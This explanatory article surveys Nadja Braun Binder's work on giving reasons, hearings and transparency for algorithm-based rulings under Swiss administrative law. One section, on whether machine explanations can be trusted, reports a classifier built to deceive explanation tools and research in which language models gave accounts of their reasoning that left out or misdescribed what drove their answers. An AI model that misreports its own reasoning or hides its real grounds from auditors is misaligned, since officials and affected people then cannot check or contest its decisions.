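# Nadja Braun Binder on transparency and explainability of algorithmic state decisions

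## Who is Nadja Braun Binder, and what does Swiss law require when an authority decides about a person?

Nadja Braun Binder is professor of public law at the University of Basel in Switzerland. In her work on algorithms, she studies what an authority owes a person under administrative law when a computer program helps decide that person's case or decides it alone. Swiss law required authorities to explain their decisions long before any of them used software that their own staff could not follow. Since 2019, partly with her Basel colleague Liliane Obrecht, she has examined whether authorities can still meet that duty, what else the person concerned may demand, and how much the public should learn about the programs in use.

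### Career and main works

Braun Binder came to the subject from government practice. After a law degree in Bern, she joined the Swiss Federal Chancellery, the staff office of the federal government, in 2001, according to the University of Basel. She worked there as a lawyer on the electronic voting project, led that project in 2006 and 2007, and headed the Chancellery's legal section from 2008 to 2011. She then worked at the German Research Institute for Public Administration, where she coordinated a programme on how digitisation transforms the state. After two years at the University of Zurich, she moved in August 2019 to the University of Basel, where she has also been vice president for people and culture since August 2023. She co-directs e-PIAF, a Basel research centre on electronic public administration, and sits on the advisory board of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a non-profit that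 scrutinises algorithmic decision-making. Obrecht was a research associate and doctoral candidate at the Basel law faculty when the two published their white papers in 2024.

Braun Binder's earliest work on automated decisions concerned German law. The University of Basel's *Publikationen* lists three articles of 2016 on fully automated administrative acts and tax assessments. Her main writings on Swiss law follow from 2019:

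- Braun Binder (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und automatisierte Entscheidungen in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, surveys the open legal questions for Swiss authorities, with many examples from abroad. The article appeared in the *Schweizerische Juristen-Zeitung* (SJZ), a general law journal.
- Three articles of 2020 continue the theme. They deal with rulings made by machines, with data protection, and with the authority's duty to investigate the facts.
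- *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (2021) is a study of legal and ethical questions that she wrote for the Canton of Zurich with Obrecht and eight other co-authors.
- Braun Binder and Obrecht (2024), in *Transparenz durch Begründung von Verfügungen*, treat the duty to give reasons. This white paper of June 2024 came out of a joint project of the universities of Zurich and Basel, with money from the Mercator foundation.
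- Braun Binder and Obrecht (2024), in *Transparenz durch öffentliches Verzeichnis*, make the case for a public register of algorithmic systems. It belongs to the same project and the same month.
- *Die Begründung von Verfügungen beim Einsatz algorithmischer Systeme* (2024), again with Obrecht, is a twelve-page SJZ article on reasons for rulings.
- *Transparenz über den staatlichen Einsatz algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme* (2024), also with Obrecht, appeared in *Aktuelle Juristische Praxis* and deals with openness about the systems that the state uses.

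The University of Basel's *Publikationen Liliane Obrecht* (2025), which runs to 16 May 2025, lists no joint work from that year. Braun Binder has meanwhile turned her attention to the courts. IUS Inhouse's *Woher und wohin?* (2026), an issue of the law faculty's magazine, describes JUKI, a three-year project in which she, Apollo Dauag and Julia Ruf study AI in the justice system, above all in the administrative courts. They work with the Center for Legal Data Science in Zurich, combine legal and empirical methods, and want to recommend ways to use AI that respect the Constitution.

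### The ruling and the duty to give reasons

The central concept in this work is the ruling (*Verfügung*), a binding decision by an authority on a particular person's rights or duties. Tax assessments, refusals of residence permits and orders to repay benefits are all rulings. Art. 5 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA) defines rulings as orders of authorities in individual cases, based on federal public law, that create, change, cancel or establish rights or duties, or that reject a request to do so. One of Braun Binder's titles from 2020, *Als Verfügungen gelten Anordnungen der Maschinen im Einzelfall…*, repeats the opening of that definition, except that it replaces "authorities" with "machines".

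An authority can issue a ruling without the agreement of the person concerned, which a contract would require. In their paper on registers, Braun Binder and Obrecht point to the resulting imbalance of power and the danger of abuse. A burglary forecast used to send a patrol to a certain street does not raise this problem, nor does a chatbot that explains how to vote, because neither determines anyone's rights. The problem does arise with an algorithm-based ruling, which an authority prepares or issues with the help of an algorithmic system. Such a ruling is partly automated if an official relies on the system's output to make it, and fully automated if it is issued without any person having assessed the case.

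Art. 29 of the Federal Constitution contains the general guarantees for proceedings before courts and authorities. Paragraph 2 gives the parties a right to be heard. The text does not elaborate, but under Swiss law this right includes speaking before an adverse ruling, seeing the file, and receiving reasons. The authority's duty to give reasons therefore follows from the constitution, and it binds federal, cantonal and communal offices, whichever procedural statute they apply.

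The APA governs first-instance proceedings before federal authorities. Art. 35 para. 1 confirms that an authority must give reasons for its rulings. Under para. 3, the authority may omit them only if it grants the parties' requests in full and no party asks for reasons. Someone who receives exactly the permit she applied for will seldom want an explanation, but she can still insist on one. If a neighbour has joined the proceedings to oppose the permit, the authority has not granted every party's request and must give reasons. An office that automates only its approvals must therefore still be able to explain them.

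According to Braun Binder and Obrecht, an authority giving reasons for a ruling has to explain which facts and legal rules it took into account in the particular case and which of them were decisive. If a canton refuses someone a subsidy for health insurance premiums, for example, it is not enough to write that she "does not meet the requirements". A letter would be sufficient if it put her household income at 71,000 francs, cited the provision that sets the limit at 65,000 and concluded that she has no claim, because she could then check both the figure and the rule. Lawyers call this fitting of facts under a rule subsumption. The person should be able to follow why the authority decided this way and not another, which is called traceability (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*), so that she can contest the ruling if she thinks it is wrong. Braun Binder held in 2019 that the duty to give reasons applies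 equally when an official follows a machine's recommendation and when the machine issues the ruling itself.

### How full the reasons must be

The person is entitled to reasons that are adequate in content and extent. Neither Art. 29 nor Art. 35 prescribes a length, and what is adequate depends on the case. Courts and legal scholars have developed criteria for how detailed the reasons must be (*Begründungsdichte*), and Braun Binder and Obrecht set out five of them.

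The more strongly a ruling affects a person's rights and duties, the more detailed its reasons must be, so an order to leave the country needs much fuller reasons than a parking charge. More detail is also required where the facts or the law are complex, because it can help the person see how the authority got from one to the other. The more discretion the authority has, the more it must say about how it used that discretion. If the law leaves it no choice, a reference to the provisions applied is normally enough. An authority that departs from its own settled practice must also explain this in detail. An office that issues large numbers of similar rulings may give shorter reasons to keep the procedure efficient.

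These criteria offer guidance but have no fixed weights, and they can conflict. An insurance office may issue thousands of similar rulings on disability pensions, which is a reason to keep its explanations brief, but each ruling determines somebody's livelihood and so calls for more detail. In a dispute, a court has to judge whether the reasons given were sufficient.

None of the five criteria concerns the tool that the authority used, so on their wording an office that introduces a program owes the same amount of explanation as before. Indirectly, the tool still matters a good deal. Automation is most useful where cases are many and alike, which is also where short reasons are legally sufficient. Where the authority has discretion, it must explain how it weighed the circumstances, and an official cannot derive that explanation from a bare score. Settled practice also becomes harder to identify.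 If a supplier retrains a system on new data, the pattern of outcomes may shift although nobody in the office has decided to change anything, and it is then unclear who would notice the departure from practice that calls for an explanation.

### Rule-based and data-based algorithms

An algorithm is a procedure that leads step by step from an input to an output. Braun Binder and Obrecht divide algorithms by where the steps come from, which largely determines how hard it is to give reasons for a ruling based on an algorithm.

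A rule-based algorithm applies rules that people have written. For example, an invented childcare subsidy program might pay 400 francs a month if the household income is below 60,000 francs and the child is under four, and nothing otherwise. A family with an income of 62,000 francs gets nothing, and anyone who reads the rule can see which condition failed. The result is traceable in principle because the program always follows the same steps and produces the same output when given the same input. But a lay reader may be unable to follow a decision tree with a great many branches, so somebody in the office has to work out which branch mattered and explain it in plain words. A real example from the 2019 article is Precobs, a program that several Swiss police forces used to forecast burglaries from if-then rules entered in advance.

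A data-based algorithm, or machine learning program, derives its own rule from patterns in training data. Suppose the same childcare office wants to know which applications to check more closely. It gives a program 20,000 closed files, each with a note on whether the stated income later proved wrong. The program looks for features that tend to accompany wrong statements, perhaps late filing or several employers in one year, and combines them into a formula that scores each new application. The formula rests on correlation, meaning that two things occur together in the data, not necessarily that one causes the other. Late applicants may have misstated their income more often in the old files, but lateness is not a ground for refusal under the law on subsidies.

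Learning from files with known outcomes is called supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the data have no such labels, and the program searches for structure by itself. Braun Binder warned her fellow lawyers that "supervised" describes the training examples and does not mean that a human oversees the system. She also said that with some learning systems, one can neither predict a decision accurately nor reconstruct afterwards how it came about. The 2024 white paper on reasons connects this problem especially with artificial neural networks, a family of machine learning methods loosely modelled on networks of nerve cells.

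A finished scoring model that the authority leaves unchanged will normally give the same application the same score each time. The white paper's account is too broad on this point, because Braun Binder and Obrecht write that data-based algorithms work with probabilities, that chance can also play a part, and that the same input therefore does not always yield the same result. Chance does affect the training of a model, and it also affects the output of a text generator that picks its next word at random from several likely ones. An applicant who gets a consistent score still lacks an explanation of it.

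### From "AI" to "algorithmic systems"

In a 2019 article, Braun Binder found the term "artificial intelligence" of little use for legal analysis, because computer scientists define it in different ways and no kind of program code marks a program as AI. She therefore set aside "strong" AI, meaning systems that would match or surpass human intellect, and concentrated on machine learning. She used "automated decision making" to mean only decisions, or support for decisions, that rest on machine learning. She noted that conventional programs can decide cases too, citing automated tax assessment in Germany, but left them out. She was interested in the legal questions raised by machines that evaluate large amounts of data in a way that people may be unable to follow.

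A drawback of that choice is that the definition excluded the Swiss programs she discussed for policing and the penal system. Being wrongly flagged as dangerous affects a person in much the same way whether the program learned its rule or someone wrote it. Precobs ran on if-then rules. ROS, a procedure for enforcing sentences across German-speaking Switzerland, used data from criminal records to sort offenders into three risk categories, which helped determine who needed further assessment. She found no sign that it relied on AI. Nor, as far as she could tell, did DyRiAS, a risk assessment program that had reportedly cast wrongful suspicion on two out of three people.

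By 2024, Braun Binder and Obrecht preferred the term "algorithmic systems", which covers every application that runs on computer algorithms, whatever the technique. They considered it more suitable for their purpose than "AI system" because it also includes other technologies with the same effects on individuals and society. They still treated machine learning separately within this term by dividing algorithms into rule-based and data-based ones.

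A term this broad also covers a spreadsheet that adds up tax deductions. That isn't a problem for the duty to give reasons, because the duty applies to the ruling and an official can explain an addition in one sentence. It is a problem for a public register, because somebody has to decide which programs belong in it. In their paper on registers, Braun Binder and Obrecht therefore concentrate on systems whose results are hard to trace or that run without human involvement. They use a narrower term, "algorithmic decision making system", for those that make decisions affecting people's rights and duties or give an official the basis for making such decisions.

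## Can a ruling based on machine learning be given proper reasons?

### The dispute in 2019

When Braun Binder wrote about this question in 2019, legal writers disagreed about whether a learning system was compatible with the duty to give reasons. In a 2018 article, David Rechsteiner had doubted that authorities could still give reasons that satisfy the rule of law, because nobody can follow the steps inside such a system. Stephan Meyer was more confident. According to Braun Binder, those on this side of the debate argue that an authority need not set out each step of the machine, just as an official who refuses a permit does not have to describe each of her thoughts. On this view, it remains open whether an AI system will be able to present its decision in a form that meets the legal requirements.

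Braun Binder did not fully agree with either side. She pointed to explainable AI, a research field that tries to make learning algorithms traceable, and left open whether it would ever be enough. But she rejected lowering the duty to give reasons merely because a system is hard to follow. This makes practical sense because an authority chooses its own tools. If opacity reduced the duty, the authority could escape it by buying a less transparent program.

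Braun Binder is most specific about partly automated rulings. She says the official must be able to state the essential grounds for the decision, even without being able to explain in detail how the program works. Where similar decisions may affect other people, she follows the German legal scholar Mario Martini in saying that the authority should at least describe the comparison group in which the algorithm placed the person and make clear which individual features decided the case.

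### An invented case: two refusals

The invented childcare programme from the previous section, open to households with an income below 60,000 francs and a child under four, shows how much this minimum achieves. Ms Keller applies, a rule-based program compares her figures with the two conditions, and the office writes:

> Your household had an income of 62,000 francs last year, made up of 58,500 francs in wages and 3,500 francs in rent. Under Article 4 of the Childcare Subsidy Act, only households with an income below 60,000 francs are entitled to the subsidy. Your daughter is two and meets the age condition, but your income is above the limit. We therefore refuse your application.

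Ms Keller can use this to check the ruling. If she received only 1,000 francs in rent, her income was 59,500 francs and she is entitled to the money.

Now suppose the office uses a data-based program that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it is that an applicant has misstated her income. The office refuses everyone who scores above 70. Ms Rossi declares 52,000 francs and has a son of three, so on her own figures she meets both conditions. The program gives every applicant 20 points to start with. It adds 30 because she had three employers in a year, 25 because she applied late and 6 because she moved recently, for a total of 81. A letter that mentioned only the score and the threshold would tell her nothing useful. One that met Braun Binder's minimum might read:

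> Our program gave your application a score of 81, and we refuse applications that score above 70. Of 500 earlier applicants with similar scores, 400 had misstated their income. Your score is high mainly because you had three employers last year (30 points) and applied late (25 points).

This letter explains the score much better. Ms Rossi can see that she would have scored 56 if she had applied on time, and she can dispute the date. She also learns that 100 of the 500 had told the truth and that the office has not checked whether she did. But the letter still fails as a justification because it gives no legal ground for the refusal. The Act makes entitlement depend on income and the child's age, and the office has not found that she fails either condition.

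The office could solve the problem by using the score only to choose which files to check. An official would then ask Ms Rossi for her payslips. If they showed an income of 61,400 francs, the office could refuse her in the same terms as Ms Keller, and if they confirmed 52,000 francs, it would have to pay her.

That solution is not always available, because some laws require a forecast, for example of whether an offender is likely to reoffend. The prediction is then part of the legal test, so the comparison group and the decisive features are directly relevant to it. Braun Binder's minimum is most useful in such cases.

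### Five functions of reasons

Braun Binder and Obrecht distinguish five functions of reasons in their white paper. An algorithm can interfere with some of these more than others.

Reasons enable an appeal by showing, in understandable terms, which considerations of fact and law led to the ruling. A list of the calculation steps is therefore not enough for a complex rule-based algorithm. Braun Binder and Obrecht think it is hardly possible to show which facts and legal provisions were decisive for the result of a data-based algorithm. Ms Rossi's score is easy to explain because it is a simple sum. But a neural network may combine hundreds of features so that the effect of a late application depends on all the other features, and the office then has no list of points to copy into its letter.

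Reasons also promote acceptance. Because an authority imposes its rulings unilaterally, it should show the person that it has considered her concerns, and ideally persuade her to agree. People who accept a ruling are less likely to appeal, which saves everyone time. To accept it, a layperson must be able to understand the letter and see how the office dealt with what she said, and both kinds of algorithm make this harder. A program that uses only income and age cannot respond to Ms Keller's remark that she has since sold the flat she was renting out.

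A third function of giving reasons is legal certainty. An authority that names the facts and provisions it applied makes its conduct predictable and encourages uniform practice. Braun Binder and Obrecht have no objection to rule-based algorithms on this point, but they think data-based ones fall far short because their results rest on correlations and possibly on chance.

Writing reasons can also be a form of self-control. An official may notice as she writes that her emotions, or even the weather, have influenced her. Bad data or faulty programming can distort software's results too, and the need to give reasons may bring discrimination to light. In a partly automated procedure, the official can make this check before she issues the ruling if she can identify and follow the factors behind the system's output. Braun Binder and Obrecht say that reasons cannot serve this function at all in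 a fully automated procedure. That seems too strict for rule-based programs, because staff can examine the rule before the office starts to use it, and correcting a mistake then protects everyone who applies later. But the office does lose the chance to notice that a particular case doesn't fit the rule.

Finally, reasons allow outside review of a ruling. An appeal body needs to know how the authority related the legal provisions to the facts and to the result. With both kinds of algorithm, it faces much the same difficulties as the person appealing.

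In their talk *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz* (2024), Braun Binder and Thouvenin, a Zurich professor of information law, sort these difficulties by cause. The absence of a human impairs self-control and acceptance. A lack of predictability impairs appeals, legal certainty and outside control, while a lack of traceability impairs every function except legal certainty. Sorting by cause is more useful to an office than the division by type of algorithm, because it separates problems that need different remedies. For instance, putting an official back into the procedure does not make a neural network easier to follow.

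### Equal inputs and unequal outputs

The objection about legal certainty relies partly on the claim that a data-based algorithm may give different results for the same input. This is usually untrue of a fixed scoring model, as the previous section explained, but retraining can make it true. An applicant who scores 68 in March might score 73 in October with the same file, and would then be refused if the threshold for refusal were 70.

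Freezing the model prevents such shifts but also stops it from learning from new decisions. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a book chapter on the duty to give reasons in Denmark and other European jurisdictions, describes this dilemma for systems that draft decisions from past cases. If the office feeds new decisions back into the training data, the algorithm increasingly learns from its own drafts. Stopping the learning after the initial phase avoids this, but the algorithm then relies on data that grow older every year. Doctors may come to diagnose an illness differently, for example, and a frozen system would go on drafting refusals that reflect the old practice.

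Even a perfectly consistent model does not guarantee legal certainty. Ms Keller could have learned in advance from the Act that 62,000 francs was too much, but Ms Rossi had no way of knowing that a late application would count 25 points against her, even if the same may have been true for everyone else who applied late. The stronger objection to a fixed model is therefore that people cannot foresee its results.

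### Legal reasons and causal explanations

Braun Binder and Obrecht also object that data-based algorithms rely on correlation, whereas reasons should show what led to the ruling. This objection confuses what causes the outcome a system predicts with what causes the system's output. Applying late does not cause anyone to misstate her income, but it did raise Ms Rossi's score from 56 to 81. A system can rely entirely on correlations and still allow an exact account of what produced its output. If that account is missing, the reason is the model's complexity.

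The law does not always require causal links either. Parliament can set the voting age at 18 without showing that turning 18 causes political maturity. The age limit binds authorities because parliament enacted it, but nobody enacted the 25 points for lateness.

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), legal scholars in Copenhagen, take this line of thought further in *What's in the Box?*, the working paper that preceded the book chapter. They distinguish a legal explanation from a causal one. Their example is a parent who asks a Danish municipality to compensate her for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The law requires, among other things, a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". If the municipality refuses, it has to name the child's illness, say what counts as serious under the law and explain why this illness falls short. It does not have to describe what went on in the caseworker's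 brain, and the scholars see no more reason to demand the mathematical weights of a program. Even accurate information of this kind would not connect the decision to its legal basis. They conclude that the standard for human decisions should apply unchanged to machines, and that a stricter one would depart from current law.

This is close to Meyer's position and partly to Braun Binder's, since she does not ask officials to explain how a program works in detail either. Olsen and colleagues differ from her over the minimum she does require. They could object that it places a special burden on machines, because no caseworker has to tell an applicant which group of earlier applicants she resembles. Braun Binder could answer that a caseworker who refused someone because similar people had lied would also have to give that reason.

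That answer has support in Danish law itself. According to *What's in the Box?*, the reasons must be truthful and correctly set out the grounds for the decision. An office may not refuse an application because of a score and then find a legal provision to cite as the reason. Even a purely legal standard therefore requires some knowledge of what led to the decision. Galetta and Hofmann (2024), writing about EU law, also treat detailed reasons in the individual case as central, and want them to connect the information used with the result.

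The Copenhagen scholars propose a safeguard they call an administrative Turing test. An official and an algorithm each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official who does not know which draft is which finalises the decision based on the more convincing one. The test would show whether a machine can write acceptable reasons, but not whether those reasons match what led the machine to its result, since a well-written pretext would also pass. Its value as a safeguard depends largely on whether the senior official decides the case herself or only picks the better draft.

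### Whether machine explanations can be trusted

Tools for explaining opaque models often change the input slightly, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula that imitates the model for cases similar to the one being explained. The formula is easier to understand than the model but only approximates it.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that explanation tools can mislead. They built a classifier that judged defendants by race alone but behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation tools generate. The tools then mostly named an irrelevant feature as the most important one. Because the classifier was designed to deceive, the result does not show how often the tools fail on honestly built models. But it matters to an authority that buys a program and has only the supplier's explanations to rely on.

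Language models can write reasons in fluent prose, which makes the problem harder to spot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which correctly justifies 95 but was not the method it had used.

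Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted hints into test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems, but they show that a plausible chain of reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

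How much this matters for a ruling depends on the authority's discretion. If the law leaves no choice, an official can check the letter against the file and the statute. If Ms Keller's income was 62,000 francs and the limit is 60,000, the refusal is correct whatever happened inside the program. Where the authority has discretion, a model might write an equally convincing letter for the opposite result. Even an official who finds nothing wrong with the letter therefore can't rule out that, say, the applicant's nationality made the difference.

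### Traceable models, shorter reasons and random samples

Braun Binder and Obrecht suggest that the law could restrict authorities to machine learning models whose results people can trace. In a simple decision tree, for instance, one can see which path the system took and which data were decisive. In a related rule, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Stanciu (2025) argues that these organisations need such a design to explain individual decisions, as Article 86 requires.

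A restriction on models is the most convincing of the proposals, because it deals with the problem before an office comes to depend on a system it cannot explain. It also avoids the doubts about explanations that a second program produces afterwards. But the grounds it makes visible may still be unlawful. A decision tree with the path "applied late, three employers, refuse" is easy to trace, yet Ms Rossi would still have a good case on appeal. The restriction would also need to limit the size of models, since a tree with thousands of branches is hardly easier to follow than a neural network.

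Braun Binder and Obrecht also think that the shorter reasons allowed for large numbers of similar rulings might extend by analogy to rule-based algorithms, which follow standard procedures too. Staff would still have to be able to give reasons on request. For data-based algorithms, they reject shorter reasons, and Braun Binder and Thouvenin call them unjustified in principle in their talk.

Their result is right, although one of the arguments for it is weak. Braun Binder and Obrecht explain that shorter reasons are acceptable in mass administration because equal inputs always lead to equal outputs there. A fixed scoring model would normally meet that condition too. The better argument is that a short reference to a provision is enough only if the recipient can look the provision up and apply it to herself, which nobody can do with a learned score. Even for rule-based programs, shortening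 the reasons gains little. It saves staff time when people write them, but a program that has compared 62,000 with 60,000 can print both numbers and the relevant article with almost no extra work.

Braun Binder and Obrecht's boldest suggestion is that, instead of making each ruling traceable, authorities could check the system afterwards and analyse its decisions as a whole, for example by random sampling. They call this a possible paradigm shift but limit it to non-sensitive areas, which they do not specify. They add that it can make up for lost acceptance only if the public trusts the automated procedure.

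Sampling can reveal problems that no single refusal letter would. Suppose an office has issued 12,000 refusals and has experts decide a random sample of 300 again. If 15 are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, which suggests some 600 wrongful refusals in all, with a plausible range from 300 to 900. Comparing men with women, or Swiss with foreign applicants, might also expose discrimination, although small groups would require a larger sample.

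But the office would have identified only 15 of the people it had wronged. The others, perhaps several hundred, would still have a letter from which they could not recognise the mistake, and the time limit for an appeal may have passed. Article 29 of the Constitution gives each party the right to reasons, and Braun Binder and Obrecht do not explain how a check on the system as a whole could satisfy it. Sampling makes much more sense as an addition to individual reasons. They also treat it as an addition when they recommend external reviews of past decisions to uncover discrimination.

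## How can a person be heard when a machine decides or advises?

The right to be heard also entitles a person to speak before an authority rules against her, while she can still influence the outcome. In a fully automated procedure, no official hears her at that point. The invented Ms Keller, whose household income was 2,000 francs above the limit for a childcare subsidy, may want to tell the office that she has since sold the flat she was renting out. If a program compares her income with the limit and issues the refusal within seconds, she learns of the problem only when she receives the ruling. A comment box on the form alone would not be enough, because the authority must also consider what she writes.

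Some Swiss tax offices already issue rulings fully automatically. Bern and Obwalden assessed about 20% of tax returns this way and St. Gallen about 5%, according to figures from 2018 to 2020 cited in Braun Binder and Obrecht's *Algorithmisch überprüfte Steuererklärung im ordentlichen gemischten Veranlagungsverfahren* (2023).

### Speaking before the ruling or objecting afterwards

In her 2019 article, Braun Binder discusses three ways to protect the right to speak. The most cautious comes from Rechsteiner, who would in principle let a program issue a ruling only if the ruling grants the person's request. An official decides all other cases and can hear the person first. This fits the APA, because Art. 30 para. 2 lets a federal authority skip the hearing if it grants the parties' requests in full. But it saves little work where refusals are common. The official who opens Ms Keller's file also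 knows that the program did not approve it, and may take that as advice to refuse.

An exception applies where procedural law provides for an objection (*Einsprache*), which obliges the authority to re-examine its own ruling. The program may then refuse first, and the authority can hear the person afterwards. Art. 30 para. 2 APA likewise requires no prior hearing if the ruling is open to objection. But the person then has to notice the mistake, explain it and meet a deadline, and someone who trusts official letters may simply accept the refusal. How useful an objection is therefore depends heavily on the reasons given in the ruling. A human also has to decide the objection, because the same program would give Ms Keller the same answer again.

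The third solution is a free-text field in the electronic application form. If the applicant writes anything in it, the program may no longer decide the case, and an official must decide it, taking the comment into account. Ms Keller could mention the sale of her flat before anyone refused her, and the official would have to consider whether the law allows the office to take the sale into account. Language models can now read such comments, so offices may be tempted to let them filter out the irrelevant ones, but then a program would again determine whether anyone hears the applicant.

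One weakness of a free-text field is that people fill it in before they know what the authority will hold against them. Ms Keller knows that income matters, but Ms Rossi, whose application the data-based program marked down for lateness, had no reason to explain why she was late. With a learned score, the office would have to tell the applicant what counts against her and give her time to reply, which amounts to an ordinary hearing. A free-text field is therefore best suited to rule-based programs with published conditions, and even there it works better alongside an objection procedure than as a replacement for one.

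### The free-text field in German law

Braun Binder cited two of her own 2016 articles, on fully automated tax assessments and administrative acts in Germany, for the free-text field. That year, the German parliament passed a law to modernise tax procedure, which added the field to the Tax Code. Under § 150 para. 7, returns that may lead to a fully automated assessment must give taxpayers a space for information they think requires an official to handle the case. Under § 155 para. 4, the tax office may issue a fully automated assessment only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and an entry in that space is such a reason. A return without an entry can also reach an official, because German tax offices use risk management systems to select returns for human checks.

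Outside tax law, the German rules are less specific. Section 35a of the general Administrative Procedures Act permits fully automated acts only if a legal provision allows them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer 2026, *Germany*, a chapter on automated administrative decisions). Section 24 of the Act obliges the authority to consider facts that a party has submitted and that the automated procedure would otherwise miss, but it does not require a free-text field.

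Since 1976, however, an exception in § 28 para. 2 no. 4 has allowed German authorities to dispense with a hearing when they issue acts using automatic equipment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think this exception needs revision because technology now offers more ways to hear people. Their point is convincing, since authorities can invite comments through an online form at almost no cost.

### Article 21 of the Data Protection Act

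The closest Swiss counterpart at federal level is Art. 21 of the revised Data Protection Act, in force since 1 September 2023. It applies to private companies and federal bodies. Braun Binder and Obrecht point out that cantonal and communal offices follow cantonal data protection law instead, even when they carry out a task under federal law.

Art. 21 concerns automated individual decisions, which rest exclusively on automated processing and either have a legal consequence for the person or affect her considerably. A ruling always has a legal consequence, so whether the provision applies to an authority's ruling depends on whether it rests exclusively on automated processing. According to the government's explanation of the bill, which Braun Binder quotes, this is the case if no natural person has assessed the facts and decided on that basis. A ruling should therefore still fall under Art.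 21 if an official clicks "approve" without opening the file, although the person concerned will find it hard to prove that nobody read it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone further. In a case about Schufa, a German company that rates creditworthiness, it held that a score can be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that heavy reliance on a score is harder to prove than the absence of a human. The judgment does not bind Swiss authorities, but if Switzerland adopted the same reading, many decisions that now count as partly automated would come under Art. 21.

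Where the provision applies, the person has the following rights:

- The company or federal body must inform her of the automated decision (para. 1).
- If she asks, she must have the chance to state her point of view, and she may demand that a natural person review the decision (para. 2).
- Neither right exists if she has expressly consented to automation, or if the decision is directly connected with a contract between her and the company or body and grants her request (para. 3).
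- A federal body must label the decision as automated. But the right to comment and to demand human review does not apply if the APA or another federal act requires no hearing before the decision (para. 4).

The last exception removes much of the protection in para. 2. If a ruling is open to objection, the APA requires no prior hearing, so the person gets the label but must object to reach a human being. The draft that Braun Binder discussed in 2019 went further, excluding comment and human review whenever any legal remedy was available, which is the case for nearly every ruling.

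### Labels for partly automated rulings

Braun Binder strongly supported the labelling duty, because only a person who knows a machine was involved can ask whether it made a mistake typical of machine learning. But she called the proposed rule a minimum and wanted the label also to state which data the system had used.

She mainly criticized the duty for covering only fully automated decisions. She expected authorities to use machine learning mostly for recommendations, which can be just as problematic. She gave the example of an Austrian employment service program that sorted jobseekers into groups with good, medium and poor prospects. The service planned to concentrate its resources on the middle group. The program counted being a woman as a disadvantage, and having children lowered a woman's rating further. It had learned this from data that correctly reflected women's position on the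 labour market, so better data would not have solved the problem. A woman who received less support because an adviser followed the program had as much reason to question it as someone a machine had turned down directly.

The labelling duty in Art. 21 still covers only fully automated decisions. In her talk *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (2022), Braun Binder listed extending it to partial automation as a proposal for future law. The argument for extending it is sound, but a duty covering all "algorithmic systems" would need a threshold. Almost every official uses software that calculates or sorts something, and a notice on every letter would soon become meaningless. The duty could, for instance, apply only where the output concerned the merits of the person's case and could have changed the result.

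A label also does not explain anything. Braun Binder and Obrecht describe it as one building block of the duty to give reasons, but insufficient on its own. They suggest adding a reference to further information, such as the authority's prior assessment of the system's effects. That would help a journalist or a lawyer more than Ms Rossi, who would still need to know why the office refused her.

### Can an official correct the machine?

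Many people demand that a human always take part, either by making the decision based on a program's suggestion or by checking an automated decision afterwards. Braun Binder and Obrecht require that in both cases the official be able, in principle, to follow the process that led to the decision and write the reasons for it. This is a useful test, because an official who can only copy the system's result into a letter has not reviewed the decision.

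Even a competent official may give a computer's answer more weight than it deserves, a tendency known as automation bias. Braun Binder and Obrecht describe a Dutch case that came to light in 2019, in which the tax authorities had used a self-learning algorithm to find fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities penalised families on mere suspicion, and tens of thousands suffered the consequences, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities. Harsh rules and political pressure to find fraud also played a part, so it is unclear from this case how much of the damage came from officials' trust in the program.

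In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with warning signals from another source. Automation bias would have made them more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, but none of the experiments found this. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, which the researchers attribute to greater awareness of discrimination after the benefits scandal.

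These results count against the idea that officials trust computers more than they trust people. They are less reassuring about human review as a safeguard, because an official who trusts a program no more than a colleague may still trust both too much. The participants also judged invented cases, without the pressure of a backlog. An official who has approved 200 correct suggestions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and has little time to check it.

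Braun Binder and Obrecht propose that authorities train their staff to understand data and that outside experts review past decisions for discrimination. Braun Binder repeated the recommendation on training to members of Zurich's cantonal parliament at a joint event with the computer scientist Bernstein (*Die digitale Verwaltung*, 2025). Outside review is the stronger remedy, because training cannot help an official see a pattern that her own files do not contain, and outsiders have less reason to defend the office's earlier decisions.

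A review at the person's request is also more promising than an official's routine approval of a program's suggestion. An official who gives routine approval sees only the file and the program's answer, while one who handles an objection also hears from the person what is wrong. But such a review helps only people who object.

### Solothurn's automated tax assessments

The canton of Solothurn has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 1 January 2025. The legal basis, § 148bis of its Tax Act, comes from the *Teilrevision des Gesetzes über die Staats- und Gemeindesteuern 2024 und 2025*, which the cantonal parliament (Kantonsrat) adopted in September 2024. Tax officials may make assessments "with the help of algorithmic decision and support systems", including machine learning.

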